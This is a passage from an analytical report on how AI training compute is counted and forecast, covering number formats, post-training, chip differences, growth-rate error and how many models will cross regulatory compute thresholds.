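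Bit-weighting also needs a counting convention. As Hawkins and Vuduc recount in *Back to Bits* (2025), the US government introduced Total Processing Performance in 2022, weighting each operation by the bit length of its inputs or outputs, whichever was longer, then quickly changed the rule to use the inputs alone. An operation that multiplies 8-bit numbers and stores a 32-bit result would have a weight of 32 under the first rule and 8 under the second. This fourfold difference is twice as large as the one from counting a multiply-add as one operation or two.

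Applying either rule to past models would involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI searched technical reports and published code for the formats of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025, and could identify only 272. The language model it used to classify the text was wrong in 8 of 194 hand-checked cases, but this 4 percent error rate is a smaller problem than the missing formats.

Unreported number formats also affect the plain count when researchers estimate it from hardware, because a chip's peak speed is typically twice as high in 8 bits as in 16. If they assume 16 bits for a model that was trained in 8, their estimate will typically be half the true value. If this happened to every frontier model in the last two years of a six-year record, true growth of 5x a year would look like 4.3x.

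This error is most likely at the frontier. Epoch AI found that models that use new formats early tend to be among the largest of their year, often around or above the 90th percentile in compute. It also could not determine the format of many recent high-profile models, because their developers published few technical details. Counting operations from the number of parameters and tokens avoids the problem, because that calculation does not use the format.

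### Where a training run begins and ends

Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. The later stages of training are called post-training. In one of these, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Epoch AI's training compute total for a model includes the compute used to pretrain any model the developer built on, but fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. Epoch classes a stage as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that or clearly used a pretrained model in a distinct phase of training. Reinforcement learning on a finished language model could meet the second criterion, but it could also belong in the total. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and another 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning would therefore have a total of either 10²⁶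 or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This choice mattered little when post-training used a small share of training compute, but that share has probably risen since 2024. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, started to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with a stronger focus on reinforcement learning at leading companies. The timing is only indirect evidence that post-training's share has grown, and the developers of leading closed models rarely publish the share of compute they use after pretraining.

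The possible size of the error is easier to calculate. The next table assumes that true training compute grows 5x a year and that the records leave out all post-training. It also assumes that post-training is negligible until two years before the end of the period, then rises to the share in the first column.

| Post-training share of compute at the end | Recorded growth, fit to six years | Recorded growth, fit to the last two years |
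|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 4.9x | 4.7x |
| 50 percent | 4.6x | 3.5x |
| 80 percent | 4.1x | 2.2x |

If estimates began to miss half of each new model's compute, a six-year trend would change little because most of its data come from before the change, but a two-year trend would show a sharp slowdown that had not happened. Anyone who suspects a recent slowdown therefore needs to know whether the newest estimates include post-training.

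Even if they do, the usual formula is a poor guide to reinforcement learning. It allows six operations per parameter for each token the model learns from, but the model first has to write its attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the developer uses every attempt for training, the total is eight. If the developer keeps only a quarter of the attempts, the model writes four tokens for each one it learns from, and the total rises to 14:

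6 + 2 × 4 = 14 operations per parameter per token

Applying the formula only to the tokens used for learning would miss 57 percent of the work. Estimates based on hardware can be too high, because chips that generate text one token at a time often spend much of that time waiting for memory, so their utilization is lower than in pretraining. Researchers who assume 40 percent utilization for a stage that achieved 10 percent would overestimate its compute fourfold.

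Epoch AI left AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero out of its preferred fit because of a similar difficulty, but leaving out every language model trained with reinforcement learning would remove much of the current frontier.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, makes the boundary even harder to draw. If the model writing the text has ten times as many parameters as the one learning from it, writing each token takes about 20 operations for every parameter of the smaller model, while learning from it takes six. Including the writing would make the smaller model's training compute 4.3 times as large. If a developer then trained five models on the same text, anyone counting their compute would have to decide whether to count the writing in full for each model, divide it among the five or leave it out.

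A still wider boundary would include experiments and discarded runs. When 8-bit training becomes unstable, for example, engineers may return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat part of the run in a more precise format. Developing the model required the discarded work, even though the final model does not contain it. Experiments and discarded runs can use a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither training runs nor inference, the running of finished models.

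Any of these boundaries can support a valid trend if researchers apply it to every model. A series that covers only pretraining for older models and the whole process for newer ones, or the reverse, could distort the trend. Listing compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and data generation separately would let readers choose the boundary themselves, but developers would have to publish the figures.

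### What developers no longer publish

Grok 4 was still the largest known training run when Epoch AI compiled its 2026 summary, so no closed model from 2026 had a public compute estimate above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at that point. Some may have had lower estimates.

Openly released models are not always better documented than closed ones. Epoch AI's table of language models gives no training compute for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and count its parameters, but the amount of training text is not visible in the finished model, so the usual formula for training compute lacks one of its two inputs.

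The missing models are more likely to be the largest ones than a random sample, because the companies that train the largest models have the most to protect. Their absence can therefore lower the fitted growth rate, whereas random omissions would only make it less certain. Suppose that the true frontier grows 5x a year for six years, but no estimate in the last year exceeds the level at which that year began. A fit to all six years would give 4.4x a year, a modest change that stays within Epoch AI's published interval, but a fit to the final year alone would show no growth.

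Estimates from benchmark scores can fill some of the gaps, but they tend to err in the opposite direction and overestimate compute, because better training methods also raise scores. The faster rise in scores since April 2024 increases this risk, because researchers who compare a new reasoning model with older ones would mistake the gains from reinforcement learning for extra pretraining. Epoch AI compares models of similar efficiency, which helps, but this requires recent models with known compute, and those are scarce.

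Compute is easier to estimate for a whole company than for a single training run, because data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the company's total computing power grew by about 4x a year. This total includes every experiment and discarded run, so nobody has to decide which ones to count. But it also includes inference, and a company can change the share of its chips it uses for any one run.

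These totals limit how fast training runs can grow. If OpenAI's largest run grew 5x a year while its total computing power grew 4x, the run's share of that total would have to grow 1.25x a year, by using a larger share of the chips or running for longer. Its share would double in about three years, which is feasible for a while but not indefinitely. The limit is tighter for the whole industry, because the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Comparing the recorded trend with such totals could reveal a large error, but the limits are too loose to distinguish 4x from 5x.

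### Chips that are hard to compare

The 2026 case for more fine-grained tracking of compute goes further than these objections by rejecting single trend lines. Its first argument is that AI work typically uses at most half of a chip's peak speed, so better software can give a developer much more usable compute without raising that peak.

The argument's second step is that chips are becoming less alike. Most AI chips keep their data in memory separate from the processor, and moving data between the two takes time. Groq builds the memory into the processor. Its chips would show as zero on a chart of separate-memory bandwidth, although they can move data about 15 times as fast as an NVIDIA B200. Other companies make processors the size of a silicon wafer, or chips with a particular model wired into the circuits. Each design has different bottlenecks, and removing one could produce a jump in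 performance that past trends for ordinary chips would not predict. AI tools that shorten chip design could make such jumps more frequent.

The proposal would replace the single trend line with a separate model for each type of chip. Each model would track bottlenecks in the chip's design, manufacture and use in data centres, and estimate the effect of removing them.

Evidence from inference supports the claim that peak speed is a poor guide to useful work. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when models work as agents on long, multi-step tasks. Li later combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that inference capacity had grown 4.6× in a year, while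 peak 8-bit computing speed had grown only 2.6×.

The Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026, and gives a 90 percent interval of 4.2x to 5.1x for the growth in inference capacity. In the modelled task, each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, so inference capacity depends heavily on the size and speed of a chip's memory. One NVIDIA GB300 chip provides eight times the inference capacity of an H200, although its advantage in peak 8-bit speed is much smaller. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supply about 73 percent of all inference capacity but only half of peak computing speed.

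Direct measurements show a similar gap. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two generations of NVIDIA systems running a large DeepSeek model. The newer system costs 1.2 times as much per hour and its specifications are at most 1.5 times as good, which suggests a gain in performance per dollar of at most 1.25x, but the measured gain reached 2.31x. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to the newer system's larger memory, which allows the work to be divided more efficiently between chips.

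These results are about running models and apply only partly to training. Pretraining processes long stretches of text at once and depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. Reinforcement learning is closer to the modelled task because much of it is generating text. As its share of training grows, estimating a run's operations from peak speed becomes riskier.

The objection is much weaker against counts based on a model's design. A model with a given number of parameters and tokens requires the same multiplications and additions on any chip. One example used to argue for fine-grained tracking is a FuriosaAI chip whose basic operation is a tensor contraction, a more general form of matrix multiplication. Its operations may use data more efficiently, but they still consist of multiplications and additions, which researchers can count in the usual way.

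Even according to this argument, ordinary AI chips will probably remain dominant until 2028, so extrapolating from them may not cause large errors before then. Varied chip designs would therefore mainly be a problem for long forecasts. They cannot have distorted the trend since 2010 much if nearly all the models in it were trained on similar chips.

### Measuring information instead of operations

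Hawkins and Vuduc want to keep a single measure but change the unit. They argue that counting operations made sense for about 40 years because people mostly assumed 64-bit numbers and two operations, addition and multiplication. Because so many number formats and types of chip are now in use, they propose measuring how much information passes from a computation's inputs to its outputs.

The idea comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. A message carries more information if it is one of many possible messages, and a choice between two equally likely possibilities carries one bit. Shannon's measure of uncertainty is called entropy. The information shared between an input X and an output Y, known as mutual information, is:

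I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before the input is known, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. For a chip that makes no random errors, H(Y|X) is zero, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the output. An operation that always gives the same result, such as multiplying by a known zero, therefore scores zero. A comparison of two numbers scores at most one bit, however long the numbers are, because it has only two possible results. Random errors in the circuits lower the score.

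Hawkins and Vuduc rate hardware using the largest value that any inputs could produce, which is roughly the total number of bits in the inputs or in the outputs, whichever is smaller. Multiplying this by the number of operations per second gives the chip's speed in bits per second, a unit that also applies to memory and networks.

They acknowledge that the rough version comes close to the US government's bit-weighting when the inputs set the limit. It would therefore lower the growth rate by about as much as in the earlier table. It also has the same weakness, because a model that learns equally well from 8-bit and 16-bit numbers would still appear to have used half as much computation in 8 bits.

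The exact version avoids part of this problem because it depends on the data. If a program performs 64-bit operations on values that would fit into 4 bits, the unused bits add nothing to the score. But calculating the score would require statistics on the numbers inside a training run, and outsiders often don't even know what format those numbers are in. The exact version could help engineers compare chips or design new formats, but nobody could use it to reconstruct a trend back to 2010.

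Processing more information does not necessarily produce more learning. Shannon deliberately left the meaning of messages out of his theory, and Hawkins and Vuduc do the same for computation. Random inputs have the highest entropy, so a chip multiplying random numbers would score very well while training nothing. Counting operations has the same defect, so the new unit is no improvement on this point.

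### A fixed count and a separate measure of usefulness

The simplest reply to these proposals is to keep counting operations by one fixed rule and to track their usefulness separately:

growth in useful compute = growth in operations × growth in usefulness per operation

Li's figures already have this form. Inference capacity grew 4.6x and peak speed grew 2.6x, so capacity per unit of peak speed grew about 1.8x. Both totals are correct, and together they separate the growth due to faster arithmetic from the growth due to better memory and links between chips. Rahman's trend at a fixed 16 bits similarly separates out the effect of changing number formats.

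Keeping the inference index separate from the count of operations also prevents errors in one from affecting the other. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half as much work as predicted, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. If the index overstates the performance of newer chips more than that of older ones, the estimate of 4.6x growth in a year is too high, but the count of operations is unaffected.

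Usefulness also changes unevenly, which makes it a poor fit for a long series. By the same index, moving from the H200 to the GB300 raised inference capacity per chip eightfold, but the next step, to NVIDIA's VR200, should raise it only about 2.2-fold. A measure that mixed operations with usefulness would show a surge followed by a slowdown, even if operations had grown steadily.

This reply works well for number formats and chip designs, where researchers can in principle know the number of operations and disagree only about their value. It doesn't work when operations are missing from the records. If a developer's post-training grew from almost nothing to half of its training compute, and the database recorded only pretraining, capability per recorded operation could double even though training had become no more efficient. A separate measure of usefulness would then count the missing compute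 as algorithmic progress.

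## How forecasters use the trend

To forecast training compute, a forecaster takes a starting model and multiplies its compute by the growth factor once for every year ahead:

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

C₀ is the starting model's training compute, g is the annual growth factor and t is the number of years. The forecaster then checks whether developers could pay for a training run of that size and get enough chips and electricity for it. Many forecasts also convert compute into an expected level of capability. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI recommends a baseline of 4x to 5x growth a year, before any allowance for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

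### Testing the method on past models

Forecasters can test the method by starting from an old model and "predicting" newer ones that already exist, which is called retrodiction. Epoch AI did this when it projected from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra, and it ran another such test for GPT-4. The last two rows of the table show the same method applied to xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, starting from GPT-4.

| Start | Target | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Epoch AI's estimate |
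|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-3 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

No prediction misses by more than a factor of two. But the first two rows are an easy test, because Epoch AI had fitted the growth rates to data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in June 2020 had only earlier models to go by and might have used any growth rate from 3x to 7x, because notable and frontier models had grown at such different rates. That would have given between 6.5 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and between 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.9 × 10²⁶ for Gemini Ultra. Both ranges contain the later estimates, but the second spans a factor of 20.

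Grok 3 and Grok 4 are a fairer test because they were released after Epoch AI's data ended in May 2024. Grok 3 fits growth of 5x a year. Grok 4, released five months later, fits 4x because it used only about 9 percent more compute than Grok 3. The compute used in the largest training run grows in jumps, so a test that ends just after a jump favours a higher rate.

The close match for Grok 4 also depends on the estimate for GPT-4, which Epoch AI based on secondhand reports. Compute grew 5.3x a year between the two models if GPT-4 used 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 3.0x a year if it used 4 × 10²⁵. Over little more than two years, a factor-of-two error in one model's compute estimate is enough to hide the difference between 4x and 5x annual growth.

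### How errors grow with the horizon

An error in the starting level and an error in the growth rate affect a forecast differently. In orders of magnitude:

forecast error after t years = error in starting level + error in growth rate × t

If the starting estimate is twice the true value, every later forecast is also twice what it should be, whether it is for one year ahead or ten, but an error in the growth rate compounds over time. The table shows the gap between two forecasts that differ only in the way described.

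| Difference between the forecasts | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level twice as high | 2x | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Growth of 5x instead of 4x a year | 1.25x | 2x | 3x | 9x |
| Growth of 6x instead of 4x a year | 1.5x | 3.4x | 7.6x | 58x |
| Doubling every 3.4 months instead of 6 | 2.9x | 24x | 200x | 40,000x |

Epoch AI's current interval for growth in the training compute of frontier language models is 4x to 6x per year. Even that fairly narrow interval leaves a ten-year forecast uncertain by a factor of 58.

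For short forecasts, the starting level matters more than the growth rate. Assuming growth of 5x a year instead of 4x takes 3.1 years to change a forecast as much as a factor-of-two error in the starting level, and about ten years to change it as much as a factor-of-ten error. Someone forecasting the training compute of next year's largest model should therefore worry more about the estimate for this year's model than about the exact growth rate.

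Starting from Grok 4, compute reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in May 2029 if it grows 4x a year and in October 2028 if it grows 5x. If Grok 4 used only half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the 4x forecast becomes one doubling time later, November 2029. For this target, the choice of growth rate and the error in Grok 4's compute each shift the date by about half a year. For a target of 10³² FLOP, the choice between 4x and 5x shifts the date by nearly 15 months, while the factor of two in Grok 4's compute still shifts it by only six.

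### The failed extrapolation of the 2018 trend

OpenAI's 2018 analysis estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, a rate that would have led forecasters to overestimate later growth. In spring 2021, Alex Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's chart in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*. He found that this compute had doubled around ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which he estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

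Part of that sudden stop may come from an overestimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute, which Epoch AI now puts at less than 1/200 of OpenAI's figure. But the trend fails even without AlphaGo Zero. Between Google's translation system GNMT in September 2016 and GPT-3 in May 2020, the record for training compute rose 47-fold, or between five and six doublings. A doubling every 3.4 months would have produced thirteen.

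Readers of Lyzhov's post argued about the estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the game StarCraft II. An earlier calculation had given 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which suggested the trend was roughly on track. Lyzhov's own figure was lower, at 2 × 10²³, mainly because he counted 12 agents in training instead of 600. A commenter lowered it further to 6 × 10²², saying Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold them. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 40, or about 18 months of growth at OpenAI's rate. An error that large in the newest data point can hide a break in the trend, but here it could do so only for a while, because the gap between the trend line and the real models kept widening.

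The trend would also have become unaffordable. In *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser projected its cost using the prices Google charged for renting its AI chips. At those prices, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450, so training GPT-3 would have cost around $1.65 million. The trend implied a model costing over $450 million by the end of 2021. By May 2023, the projected cost would match that of the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, and in June 2026 it would exceed US GDP.

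Their inputs were rough, but this hardly affected the conclusion. They assumed that the chips always ran at full speed, but considered $4.6 million a more accurate figure for GPT-3. Using that cost throughout would bring each date forward by only five months. Cheaper computing wouldn't change the dates much either. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, which they considered rapid, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026.

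Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation for the supply of chips. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and that by December 2025 the trend would require all the chips in data centres to work on a single model for three years. If the supply were ten times larger than they estimated, that date would come a year later. The same error would move the date by 20 months if the doubling time were 6 months instead of 3.4 months, because slower growth takes longer to make up a tenfold difference.

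They were right that the 3.4-month doubling could not continue. Their trend line, extended to July 2025, gives about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the estimate for Grok 4. They were less clear about when the 3.4-month doubling had ended. They wrote that it had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but also that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies a doubling every 4.8 months.

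A limit of this kind shows that a trend must break before a certain date, but not what growth will look like afterwards. Lohn and Musser expected a gradual slowdown and a shift towards better algorithms and more specialised applications. CSET, the research centre where both worked, later said in its *Summary of Scaling AI* that growth in the largest models was slower at the start of this decade than in the 2010s, and that there were signs of weaker demand for them. Growth did slow, but only to 4x or 5x a year, which was enough to multiply the largest training run more than a thousandfold in the five years after GPT-3.

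### What could bend the line

Whether the present trend continues depends on how much developers spend, how much computing a dollar buys and how long each training run lasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the compute of the largest training run by multiplying these three factors. In its median scenario, spending on hardware for the largest run grows about 3x a year, hardware performance per dollar 1.3x, and the length of the run about 1.13x. Together they give 4.4x a year, close to the 4.6x that Epoch AI uses for training compute as a whole.

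Spending contributes most of the growth. Continued growth at this rate would require a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, find the results disappointing and stop at about $30 billion. In its aggressive scenario, investors pay for a $1 trillion cluster because they expect AI to automate much of the economy. If spending levelled off, better hardware and longer training runs would still increase compute by about 1.5x a year, doubling it every 22 months, about as slowly as before 2010.

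Investors may also keep funding larger projects, but at a slower pace. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in scale lengthens the time between starting a project and releasing a product. When a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain, investors have reason to fund one stage and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each stage takes longer than the last, so compute growth slows even if investors still have money to spend.

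**Electricity** is the strongest constraint up to 2030, according to Epoch AI. An early version of its forecast put the cluster for the largest run at $300 billion in the median scenario. Epoch AI cut this to $200 billion because the total power needed to train all the models in its projection looked unrealistic for 2030. Even then, training would need about 50 gigawatts, half of the roughly 100 that Epoch AI expects AI data centres worldwide to have by 2030, up from about 11 in 2024. The aggressive scenario needs 700 gigawatts for training alone, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

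**Chip supply** leaves more room for growth than the size of individual training runs suggests. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has computing power equal to about 1.7 million NVIDIA H100 chips, and that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading developers. A developer's computing power could therefore grow faster than the total supply for some years if it bought or rented a larger share.

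Forecasters can also check the trend against plans for individual data centres. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, with about 24,000 chips, with a site in Abilene, Texas, that should have 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026. The combined speed of the chips rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55x a year. The Abilene site could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. These figures come from hardware alone, so they don't depend on what developers disclose about their models. They show that a developer could stay close to the trend in 2026, but not that any developer has used a whole site to train one model.

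**Run length** has a limit. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who starts a very long run commits to methods that will be out of date before it ends. Past a certain length, the developer would get a better model by starting later. Epoch AI estimates this length at about nine months, with a range of six to fourteen. Using data on 38 large language models, it also finds that run length has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. On that trend, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

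If training runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5x to 3.6x a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but this would cost more.

Epoch AI's two projections of run length disagree. The median forecast behind its model counts starts at 100 days and grows 13 percent a year, which would put the nine-month limit in the 2030s. The other projection grows 1.4x a year, and from the same start it would reach the limit around 2028. The slower forecast allows for the possibility that competition will push companies to release models often and keep runs short. If runs do lengthen that slowly, run length would already be adding less to compute growth than it used to, so reaching the limit would make less difference.

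### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The next model in a series does not always use more training compute than the last. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than even its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

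Epoch AI explains that, until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use far more compute to post-train reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, if $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training produce a certain level of performance, the new methods could reach it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

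This explains why OpenAI could do better with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, that would have taken more experiments, training tasks and time than OpenAI had. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Its total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

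In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow tests whether the episode shows that larger models had stopped improving. The test uses Meta's eight Llama 3 language models of 2024, which came out within eight months and so differ mainly in scale. The relationship between their compute and benchmark scores predicts how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 did at least that well, which suggests that pretraining still worked as before and that post-training had become the cheaper way to improve.

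That test assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI has not published the figure. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests about 3 × 10²⁶, while in mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 6.4 × 10²⁵, a low-precision figure that it inferred from benchmark scores. For models whose compute Epoch knows, that method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If Epoch's estimate is right, GPT-4.5 did much better than the Llama trend predicts, but it is also harder to be sure that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. A fivefold disagreement makes little difference to a fifteen-year trend but a great deal to a comparison of two models.

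GPT-5 shows that the best model is not always the largest. This is consistent with the trend in the largest training runs, which does not require each new model to be larger than the one before. Epoch AI notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while growth of 4x a year over that period would be 32-fold. Anyone who had used the trend to predict the compute of the best available model would have been wrong by more than a factor of ten.

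Epoch AI expected the divergence to be temporary. By one estimate, the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, so it would soon make up a large part of the total, and further improvement would again require much larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though shortages of training data or suitable tasks could prevent this. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction can't be tested without an estimate of that model's compute. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

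### Forecasting how many models pass a threshold

Some forecasters use the trend to predict how many models will exceed a given amount of compute. These predictions matter to governments because the EU's AI Act and a US framework of January 2025 used thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, respectively, to single out models for extra requirements.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the total compute available for AI. They average two annual growth rates, 6.3x from past training runs and 3.4x from a forecast of chip supply and use. They give the second three times as much weight, which produces 4.1x. They then assume that 40 percent of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

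The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, the division followed a simple rule:

share of compute used by models up to size m = (m / largest model)^k

The exponent k was close to 1. With k = 1, models smaller than a tenth of the largest use a tenth of all training compute, and larger models use the other 90 percent. The simulation fills each size range with random models until it has used up the compute for that range, then counts the models above each threshold.

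The table compares the results with the median scenario in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, which starts from the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year. The ranges are 90 percent intervals, and all counts are cumulative.

| By the end of | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
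| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | about 30 |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | not stated |

The two forecasts are close at first, but Epoch AI's reaches about 80 models one year before the other does. By the start of 2030, its three scenarios range from 61 to 528 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 235.

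Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts always fell within the 90 percent intervals. They had also used data from those years to set up the simulation, which weakens this support. The 2025 count is a better test, but the true number is uncertain. In mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22.

The assumed growth rate matters more at higher compute thresholds. When Kumar and Manning gave both growth rates equal weight, total compute grew about 4.9x a year, compared with about 3.7x when they put nine-tenths of the weight on the slower rate. The median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 was 195 in the first case and 150 in the second, a difference of 30 percent. Above 10²⁷ FLOP, it was 41 and 15. By 2028, 10²⁵ FLOP is far below the frontier, so most large models pass it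 at either growth rate, but only models near the frontier reach 10²⁷.

A counting error matters less than these differences. If every compute estimate were twice the true value, the effect would be the same as doubling the threshold, and the count would lag about six months behind the forecast. Interpolating from the table, the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 would be about 141 instead of 165, well within the published interval. Epoch AI reached a similar result when it varied its inputs one at a time. Its starting value for chip performance could be off by a factor of two because of the number format and by a factor of up to three because of utilization, yet hardware performance was one of the least important inputs. By comparison, its scenarios for spending on the largest run in 2030 range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of about 33.

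The choice of models has a larger effect. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's notable models, which cover the frontier well but leave out many smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 were notable. Kumar and Manning tried to allow for the missing models by assigning smaller models a larger share of the compute. With k between 0.5 and 0.7, their median forecast for the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 rose from 165 to 359.

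They also forecast how many new models each year would use training compute within a factor of ten of the largest model so far. The median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, because the threshold rises as the largest model's compute grows. An error that multiplied every compute estimate by the same factor would not change this count, because the ratios between models would stay the same.

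### Algorithmic progress and the step to capability

Forecasting capability requires a further assumption, because better algorithms allow developers to do more with the same number of operations. Forecasters often combine the two as effective compute:

growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × algorithmic progress

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) projected that effective compute could reach about one million times that of GPT-4 within the cost and hardware limits it expected, but it was less certain about when this would happen.

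Much of that uncertainty is about how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 6x. Its forecast of model counts cites published estimates between 1.8x and 5.3x. The next table compares the 1.8x to 5.3x range with two other sources of error.

| Source of uncertainty | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting error of a factor of two in the starting level | 2x | 2x | 2x |
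| Training compute growing 4x or 5x a year | 1.25x | 2x | 3x |
| Algorithms improving 1.8x or 5.3x a year | 2.9x | 26x | 220x |

Uncertainty about algorithms is larger than a factor-of-two counting error after a single year, and about a hundred times as large after five.

A million times GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. If training compute grows 4.5x a year from March 2023, with algorithmic progress of 5.3x a year, effective compute reaches that level in mid-2027. With algorithmic progress of 1.8x a year, it gets there in late 2029, more than two years later. If GPT-4 had used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, and the target stayed at 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the date would be only three or four months later.

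More accurate compute counts could narrow the range of estimates for algorithmic progress a little, since random errors and unrecorded post-training can both make that progress look faster than it was. But much of the disagreement would remain even with perfect counts. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods give a tenfold saving, but it considers that figure rough, partly because the size of the saving depends on the benchmark.

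## Uses that need a precise figure

If every estimate of training compute is half the true value, forecast dates are about six months too late, but the fitted growth rate doesn't change. The same error matters more for decisions about a single model, such as whether a law applies to it, how large to make it, whether it is more efficient than a competitor's, or how many chips to rent for it.

### Legal thresholds

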